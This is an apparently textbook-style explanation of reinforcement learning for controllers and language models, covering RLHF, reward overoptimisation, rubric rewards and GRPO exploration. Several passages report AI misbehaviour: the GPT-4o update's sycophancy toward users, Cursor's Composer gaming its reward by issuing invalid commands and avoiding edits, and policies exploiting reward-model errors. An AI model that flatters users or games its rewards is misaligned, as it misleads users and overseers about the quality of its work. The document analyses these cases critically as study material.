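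| Average shortfall in supply temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Average run of the gas units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

Each factory test lasted only three days and started with a different amount of stored heat, so the small difference in cost means little. The temperature shortfall tripled, which is harder to dismiss.

Even in simulation, the controller did not do what its designers wanted. It never ran the second gas unit, and it kept switching the store between charging and discharging, which steadied temperatures but happened regardless of electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues blame the reward weights, the discounting of future rewards, and the lack of price and demand forecasts among the controller's inputs.

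Discounting is a serious problem here because the controller acts every three minutes, so 12 hours is 240 steps. Suppose it can spend €5 to fill the store now and save €8 12 hours later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the saving counts for only 8 × 0.99²⁴⁰ = €0.72, so the controller should leave the store empty. With 0.999, it counts for €6.29, and filling the store is worthwhile.

The weights are also hard to set because gas and electricity have prices, but a cold production line and an extra engine start do not. The team set the weights for these unpriced outcomes using the existing rules as a reference. In simulation, the learned controller still cut the gas units' average run from 15.6 hours to 4.4. This is above the manufacturer's minimum of three hours, but it means many more starts and more wear. A higher penalty for each start would have discouraged this, but nobody knows exactly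 how high it should be.

Control switched to the factory's rules whenever the storage temperature left its permitted range, so the experiment was safe. A fallback like this prevents damage but doesn't make a poor policy useful.

### Guaranteed safe exploration

None of these systems came with a mathematical guarantee of safety while learning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers one. The method starts with many simulated versions of the machine, drawn at random from those consistent with prior knowledge. Before each episode, it searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose expected harm stays below a set limit, with a small margin, in every version. Harm can be measured in different ways, such as by the force of collisions. Data from each episode then narrow the differences between the versions, which allows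 bolder policies.

The method also requires each policy to visit situations that the model is uncertain about. If the policy with the highest reward already does so, the method adds no extra exploration. Exploration stops when no safe policy would be informative enough.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the method runs has an expected total cost within the limit. The designer chooses δ. It rests on these assumptions:

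- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
- Engineers already have an approximate model of the machine and know a bound on its error.
- At least one policy is safe, with some room to spare, in every version that the bound allows.
- There are enough simulated versions for one of them to be close to the real machine.

The last condition can be very hard to meet. Suppose a random version has a 10% chance of being close enough in any one measurement. To be 95% sure that at least one version is close in every measurement, the method needs 29 versions for a machine with one measurement, 2,995 for three and about 3 million for six. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof does not cover the smaller number.

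They also tested a version of the method on a fast remote-controlled car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. This version started from recorded drives, improved on its initial policy and kept collisions within the limit. A variant that checked only the average prediction had worse collisions while learning. Because the car had 45 measurements, the team used an ensemble of neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

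Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only expected cost. An average cost of 1 per run could mean a scratch costing 1 every time or damage costing 1,000 once per 1,000 runs, and the owner of a tokamak would not consider those equivalent. The method also learns in separate episodes, so somebody has to return the car to its starting position after each one. A chiller plant cooling an occupied building can't be reset this way.

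## Rewarding language models with human judgement

A language model can practise by trial and error without doing damage, but no program can measure whether a letter of condolence is tactful. For tasks like this, developers ask people to judge a sample of answers and train a reward model to predict how people would judge the rest.

### From comparisons to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word of web text, into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

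1. The model learned to imitate good answers that people had written, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings.
3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a policy-gradient algorithm, PPO, made high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step is a bandit problem, since each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward.

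A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula converts the scores of two answers into the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible. If they prefer one answer to another nine times out of ten, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln 9, or about 2.2. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to every score would not change the probabilities.

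### A penalty for drifting

The reward model has seen only certain kinds of answer, mostly from the model that imitated the contractors. Like a bidding network trained on old logs, it can badly overrate answers unlike any in its data. OpenAI therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy π maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ],

where π₀ is the starting model, E is the average over prompts and the policy's own answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become more likely than it was at the start loses some of its reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the policy that maximises this objective:

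π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The starting model gives A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 2.

| Penalty | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 10% |
| Strong, β = 2 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| Weak, β = 0.2 | 5.7% | 94.3% |
| None | 0% | 100% |

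With the strong penalty, the weights are 0.9 × e^(1/2) = 1.48 for A and 0.1 × e^(2/2) = 0.27 for B, so B's probability is 0.27/1.76 = 15.5%. With the weak penalty, B's reward after the penalty is 2 − 0.2 × ln(0.943/0.1) = 1.55. A's is also 1.55, because A has become rarer and the penalty term now adds to its reward, so shifting more probability between them would not help.

The penalty also limits exploration, because the policy learns only from answers that it writes. Suppose a third answer, C, has a score of 5, and the starting model gives it once in a million times. Under the strong penalty, the best policy gives C about seven times in a million, so training would hardly ever encounter it. Under the weak penalty, the best policy gives C 97% of the time, but the policy still has to write C by chance before training can reinforce it, and it probably wouldn't do so in 100,000 attempts. If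 the starting model never gives an answer, the policy can't give it without incurring an infinite penalty.

Whether this is a loss depends on C. The penalty applies in the same way whether C is an excellent answer that the starting model rarely produces or nonsense that the reward model scores too highly.

### What InstructGPT achieved

InstructGPT, which OpenAI offered to customers through its API, was the first large deployment of this method. Contractors preferred the largest version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time (± 3 points), and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

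Those comparisons combine the effect of imitation with that of the reward model. Comparing InstructGPT with the version trained only to imitate people is a better test of the reward model, and InstructGPT won that comparison about 73% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

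Ouyang and colleagues also asked workers who had produced none of the training data to judge the models, in case the original contractors had unusual tastes. The two groups had similar preferences, but both came from the same suppliers, so the comparison doesn't show how well the model suits people with different views.

In 72.4% of cases, the reward model predicted the choice made by a contractor whose judgements it was trained on. For contractors left out of its training, the figure was 69.6%. The contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so part of the reward model's apparent error is disagreement among people, which a larger network can't remove.

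Contractors also put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, but put truthfulness and avoiding harm first in the final evaluation. If a user asked for something harmful, an answer could therefore get a high reward in training but a low rating in the evaluation. Training also lowered scores on several standard language tests, though OpenAI greatly reduced this loss by mixing in some ordinary training on web text.

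### When the score rises and quality falls

A policy that keeps improving against a reward model will eventually exploit the model's errors. Measuring when this happens would take very many human judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against them, and checked the results with the gold model.

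The smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell, a pattern called overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the formula

R = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the policy's drift. Drift is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's answers, the same quantity that β multiplies in the penalty. In the two-answer example, it is 0.015 under the strong penalty and 1.96 under the weak one.

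With invented values of 1 for a and 0.4 for b, the gold score reaches 1.79 at a drift of 20, falls to 1.35 at 64, and returns to zero, the starting model's level, at about 148. Someone who watched only the smaller model's score would see steady progress throughout.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimise more than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same drift. In Pan and colleagues' traffic task, by contrast, larger networks found an exploit that smaller ones missed. However, the language experiment examined only two policy sizes closely, and its reward model was imperfect in a different way.

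At any given amount of drift, the gold score was about the same with the drift penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. This suggests that a penalty can keep a policy from passing the peak but can't make the peak higher, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

### Later work on overoptimisation

Later research has changed this picture in two ways. First, it has found overoptimisation even in methods that don't fit a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, which Kuaishou adapted for its video survey. Rafailov and colleagues used three such methods to train models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell as drift increased. With weak penalties, the models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.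 The smallest model overoptimised most. In these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so a small policy has the weaknesses of a small reward model.

The other change concerns the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as choosing the best from many possible answers using a limited number of comparisons. In their simplified model, where answer quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gain over the starting model can't exceed

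σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

K is the allowed drift, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt. When K is smaller than the logarithm, more drift could help. When the logarithm is smaller, the data limit the best achievable quality, and more drift gives the policy room to exploit errors without raising that limit.

The drift that the data can justify grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. If every answer is relevant, a thousand comparisons justify a drift of about 7.6, and a million justify about 14.5, which is less than twice as much.

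Experiments by Aouad and colleagues supported the slow growth. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and measured the best quality each could achieve. When labels had no noise, a curve based on √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation, far more than curves proportional to M or √M. Plain log M fitted the smallest reward model almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns.

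Both this study and Gao and colleagues' used a model in place of human judges. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new policy. The results are good evidence that a fixed reward model is useful only up to a point, but a developer can't use them to locate the peak for real users. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends checking the final system against human judgements not used in training and with prompts designed to make it fail.

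Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. This corrects the reward model's errors on the kinds of answers the policy now gives, much as live data corrected Facebook's notification system. OpenAI describes repeating this process for InstructGPT, although most of its comparisons came from models trained only to imitate people.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

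Live users can supply far more judgements than contractors, but they judge different things. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, to reduce the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

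OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably increased the flattery further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

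Changes that are harmless alone can combine badly. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan, and the main reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.4 points. Two changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.3. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores 0.1 higher, so testing each change separately reveals no problem. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher.

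The tests before release missed the problem. The update did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of those required for release measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the user data was positive.

The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that the update had used as a reward. If people rate flattering answers highly, the test will favor those answers too. OpenAI also admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user may enjoy hearing that a plan is brilliant but regret it a month later, after the rating has entered the training data.

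OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and treat behaviour or personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is hard to quantify and A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its other tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

This is the company's own early assessment. It does not include the weights of the reward signals or an experiment that removes one change at a time, so although the thumbs ratings probably contributed, they have not been shown to be the main cause.

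### Training on accepted code

The code editor Cursor learns from a more specific kind of feedback. Its Tab model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, predicts what a programmer will do next and may show a suggestion. The programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The programmer's response supplies the reward, so no reward model is needed. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how Cursor used this feedback in 2025 to reduce distracting suggestions.

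Their simplified reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model should therefore make a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 at a 40% chance and −0.15 at a 10% chance. A designer who wanted a threshold of 40% would use rewards of 0.6 for an accepted suggestion and −0.4 for a rejected one.

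A weakness of this reward is that it is the same for any accepted suggestion. Completing a word with a 95% chance of acceptance would have an expected reward of 0.70, while writing a ten-line function with a 50% chance would have an expected reward of only 0.25. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes the size of the suggestion into account.

The model explores on real users because its choices are partly random. The policy-gradient formula requires data from the current policy, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can calculate the next update. Releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. When the model shows nothing, Cursor doesn't learn whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion. If the model starts showing too few suggestions in some situation, Cursor will collect little data that could correct it.

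The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 30% of them. If the 28% is a relative increase, the change looks like this:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 1,000 | 790 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 38.4% |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |

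Programmers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected about 30% fewer. The reward was meant to achieve this, but Cursor does not describe how it made the comparison or give a margin of error.

The feedback has two advantages over ChatGPT's ratings. Programmers respond to every suggestion they see, whereas people rate a chatbot's answer only when they choose to. And a programmer who accepts bad code soon has to fix it, which discourages careless approval. But someone still has to define what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, treats a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who stops to read a long suggestion carefully could therefore penalise it by accident.

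### From suggestions to coding agents

In March 2026, Cursor described using the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits whole projects and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can collect users' responses, update the model, test it for regressions and release it about every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

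Composer also learned to exploit two flaws in its reward. The first was that Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the agent issued an invalid command. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer learned to issue an invalid command and so avoid a negative reward. If success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 30% chance of success, trying earns −0.4 on average, which is worse than having the example discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

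The second flaw was that Composer could avoid a penalty on risky tasks by asking the user to clarify instead of writing code, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never made asking a worse choice than editing. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Tab also always gets a reward of zero for showing nothing. This works as the designers intended because the programmer is free to type, whereas a coding agent that does nothing leaves the user's task undone.

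Cursor argues that live users are harder to fool than a simulated benchmark because they are trying to get work done. This is plausible for code, which has to run. But the GPT-4o update shows that it isn't true of every product, since users can like an answer that is bad for them.

Live feedback supplements Composer's training in simulated projects but has not replaced it. Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and software tests supplied some of the rewards. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports that SpaceX has since bought the company for $60 billion. The product has been called Grok Build since November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

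### Biases of human and model judges

The best-documented bias is toward longer answers. People often prefer them, perhaps because they tend to contain more information, and a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for every 100 words. Padding an answer from 200 words to 700 without adding any information would then raise its score by 1 point, and the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that people prefer the padded version to the original 73% of the time.

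Rafailov and colleagues cite an earlier study in which answers kept getting longer during direct preference optimisation but stopped getting better. In their own experiments, smaller models relied on length more than larger ones. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length is probably only the easiest of several flaws to detect. Reward models can also give higher scores to particular formatting or reflect the habits of individual annotators.

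The bias towards agreement is harder to correct than the bias towards length because it depends on what the user already believes. A developer can measure length by counting words, but has to know that a business plan is poor to recognise praise for it as flattery.

Using a language model as the judge makes judgements much cheaper but does not remove these biases, especially if the judge was trained on human preferences. It can also hide them if the same judge supplies both the reward and the final score, because any weakness in the judge that the policy exploits in training will also raise the policy's test score.

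### Written rubrics as rewards

One way to make a judge less impressionable is to give it a checklist. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, usually with a good reference answer to work from. A second model judges which criteria an answer meets. The reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

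where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Here is an invented rubric for a question about sudden chest pain, with the weights the researchers used for each type of criterion:

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Says not to drive to hospital | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
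| Explains possible causes | Optional | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids dismissing the pain as indigestion | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | | **0.76** | **0.66** |

Padding doesn't raise an answer's score unless it meets another criterion. But a weighted sum lets minor points make up for an essential one, so answer B gets 0.66 even though it leaves out what the person most needs to know. Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This avoids fixed weights but makes it harder to see why an answer got its score.

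Rubrics used this way beat a judge's unaided scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test. The gain on the science test is more trustworthy because the same model acted as judge in training and on HealthBench.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 23.9% |
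| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a good reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2, so much of the benefit came from the expert knowledge in the reference answers. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question because it missed what mattered to each one.

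Developers now use rubrics to train models on many tasks that a program can't check, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes their spread to systems that handle images as well as text. Rubrics can also help where a program can check the answer, because a language model can make two mistakes that cancel out and still get the right result. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), some researchers use rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss. Others use program-checked rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open questions, and found that the combination worked better than either alone.

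## Exploration in language models trained on checkable answers

A rubric needs a judge to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, but a short program can do the judging when a maths problem has a known answer or code has to pass a set of tests. This is called a verifiable reward. It takes little compute, and flattery doesn't raise it. Exploration is then the harder part, because the model learns only from answers it happens to write. If all its answers to a problem are wrong, the reward gives it no information about how to improve.

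### A reward from a program

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known public account of this kind of training. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. Half the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct or the code passed its tests, and half on whether the model put its reasoning between the required markers.

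The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning, but during training the answers grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. DeepSeek avoided reward models for these tasks because policies tend to exploit them in long training runs, and retraining the reward models takes substantial compute.

A program that checks answers can also make mistakes, for example by rejecting "1/2" because the stored answer is "0.5". *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and two universities, reduces such errors by rewriting problems so that every answer is a whole number. If the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asks for a + b + c, so (3 + √5)/2 becomes 10. However, the wrong answer (2 + √5)/3 also becomes 10, so the simpler check can accept wrong answers that a check of the original form would reject.

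### Learning from a group of answers

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the program scores each one. GRPO then calculates an advantage for answer i,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

and makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The group's average serves as the baseline, so GRPO doesn't need the separate value network that PPO trains for this purpose.

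If the model writes eight answers and one is correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.331. The correct answer's advantage is 0.875/0.331 = 2.65, and each wrong answer's is −0.125/0.331 = −0.38. If seven of the eight are correct, each correct answer gets 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have the largest effect per answer.

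Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, so rewarding a correct answer also reinforces any unnecessary steps in it.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. When the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, only 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7% of groups contain a right answer. The table shows how often a group contains both right and wrong answers.

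| Chance that one answer is right | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% |

DeepSeek used groups of 16. That helps, but the problems with the most left to teach still produce very little signal.

*DAPO*'s training system discards groups of answers that are all correct or all incorrect and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This was the most effective of its changes to GRPO. The table shows scores on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with each row adding one change to those above it.

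| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Loosen the upper clip (explained below) | 38 |
| Penalise very long answers gradually | 41 |
| Weight every token equally, instead of every answer | 42 |
| Discard groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

These scores are useful for comparing the changes but not for judging current models. The competition has only 30 problems, so the last gain of 8 points equals between two and three problems. Each gain may also depend on the order in which the team made the changes.

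Discarding groups stops the problems a model always fails from diluting the update, but it doesn't help the model solve them. Sampling more answers per problem gives rare successes a chance to appear. NVIDIA took this approach in its BroRL method and reports that the share of problems passing such a filter rose from 41% to 62%. At those rates, a developer would need to try about 830 problems instead of 1,250 to fill a batch of 512, although each problem would require more answers.

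### Why the model's choices narrow

A language model explores by drawing each token at random from its own probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum covers the possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69. If one has a probability of 99%, the entropy is 0.06, and the model will almost always write the same thing. When that happens throughout an answer, the eight answers in a group become nearly identical, and they tend to be all right or all wrong.

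Training can raise or lower entropy. Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 90% of the time and method B 10% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If A works, training might move the split to 95% and 5%, and entropy falls to 0.20. If only B works, training might move it to 80% and 20%, and entropy rises to 0.50. Models are more often right when they are confident, so the first case is more common and entropy falls on average.

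Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived this result and measured the decline in 11 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps, and scores improved very little in the last two-thirds of training.

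They also found that a simple formula relates a model's score R on test problems to its entropy:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and its training data. At zero entropy the score reaches its ceiling, b − a. With invented values of 0.1 for a and 0.6 for b, an entropy of 0.7 gives a score of 40%, an entropy of 0.1 gives 49%, and the ceiling is 50%. A developer who saw the entropy at 0.1 would know that more training of the same kind could add only about one point.

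The formula fitted maths and coding tasks in four families of models, and changing the algorithm barely changed the curve. For one family, Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. The formula is therefore useful for deciding whether to continue a run.

The relationship between entropy and score is weaker evidence that low entropy causes the plateau. Both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could relate them even if something else caused both. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting findings, including experiments in which scores improved when researchers deliberately reduced entropy. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other models and training data have shown different patterns. A better test is to keep entropy high and see whether the model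 ends up with a higher score.

### Ways to keep the model exploring

The traditional remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective. Cui and colleagues found that its effect was very sensitive to its weight. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy steady but did not improve scores. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one used in training on human preferences, also kept entropy steady but lowered scores.

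Another remedy changes the clip, a limit that GRPO takes from PPO. After each round of sampling, the clip removes the incentive to raise a token's probability above about 1.2 times its previous value. A token at 1% can therefore rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. *DAPO* raises this limit to 1.28 times and leaves the limit on decreases unchanged. If a useful token starts at 1% and reaches the limit in every round, it takes 22 rounds to get to 50% under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

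*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this change with theory and experiments, finding that the upper limit reduces entropy and the lower limit increases it. DeepSeek used a far looser upper limit in the first stage of training R1, allowing a token to become 11 times as likely. The company warns that setting this limit low blocks updates for many tokens, while setting it high can make training unstable.

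Cui and colleagues instead targeted the few tokens that cause most of the decline, those where the model was already confident and the advantage was high. Their Clip-Cov method randomly selects tokens from this group, amounting to 0.02% of all tokens, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov penalises changes to the most extreme tokens in the group. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests.

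| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a looser upper clip | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

All four versions already discarded groups of answers that were all correct or all incorrect, so these gains are in addition to any from that filtering. The larger model gained more, perhaps because it had more good alternatives to find. The experiment suggests that losing entropy limits scores, at least for these models.

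Higher entropy alone is not enough, since a model that writes random words also has high entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons, describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed up but accuracy fluctuated. In another run, with Clip-Cov, the model did well early on, but its answers later became much too short.

Exploration bonuses can also target particular tokens. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy tends to be high at words that direct the reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and where a model checks its own work. Its method adds a capped bonus to the advantage of high-entropy tokens. But *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that such bonuses can make entropy fall faster, because they enlarge updates that may already be reducing it.

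### Graded difficulty and partial credit

Developers can also choose problems that the model solves some of the time. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compared easier and harder training problems using the same total number of sampled answers. Medium difficulty gave the best average score across five mathematics tests in all three model settings tested. This is consistent with the table of mixed groups, since medium problems produce the most groups containing both right and wrong answers. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes a complementary approach that gives extra weight to the hard problems that remain after *DAPO*'s filter.

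As the model improves, medium problems become easy and the developer has to find harder ones. Cai, Fang and colleagues did this in three rounds in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). In each, they measured how many attempts the model needed to solve each problem, up to 256, and chose 20 problems at or just beyond its limit. They then trained it briefly on solutions in a format designed to teach reasoning, and continued with GRPO on a suitable range of problems.

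The share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary training reduced it by 0.5 points. The solutions came from a teacher, so the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. But the method used only 20 examples per round, and it may be an efficient way to make problems the models previously couldn't solve usable for training.

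Partial credit can provide a training signal even when every final answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers to a five-step problem, and one answer gets three steps right while the others get only one right. With a reward of 0.2 per correct step, the first answer earns 0.6 and the others earn 0.2 each, and GRPO can use this difference to train the model.

However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes the size of the difference between them. The better wrong answer therefore gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get in a group of failures. Training could then strongly reinforce a small improvement that doesn't lead to a correct answer.

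The step checker also has to be reliable. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that rewarding correct steps improved accuracy and reduced the number of right answers reached by faulty reasoning. They used artificial arithmetic problems, for which a program could check every step against a known solution. Most real problems can be solved in several ways, so checking steps usually requires another model, which has the weaknesses that led DeepSeek to avoid using one.

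### Do the models gain new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model, before reinforcement learning, solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

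| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that open models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but worse with tens or hundreds. They tested models with up to 32 billion parameters. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

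With so many attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On 25 school-level problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24, and the trained model for 23. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

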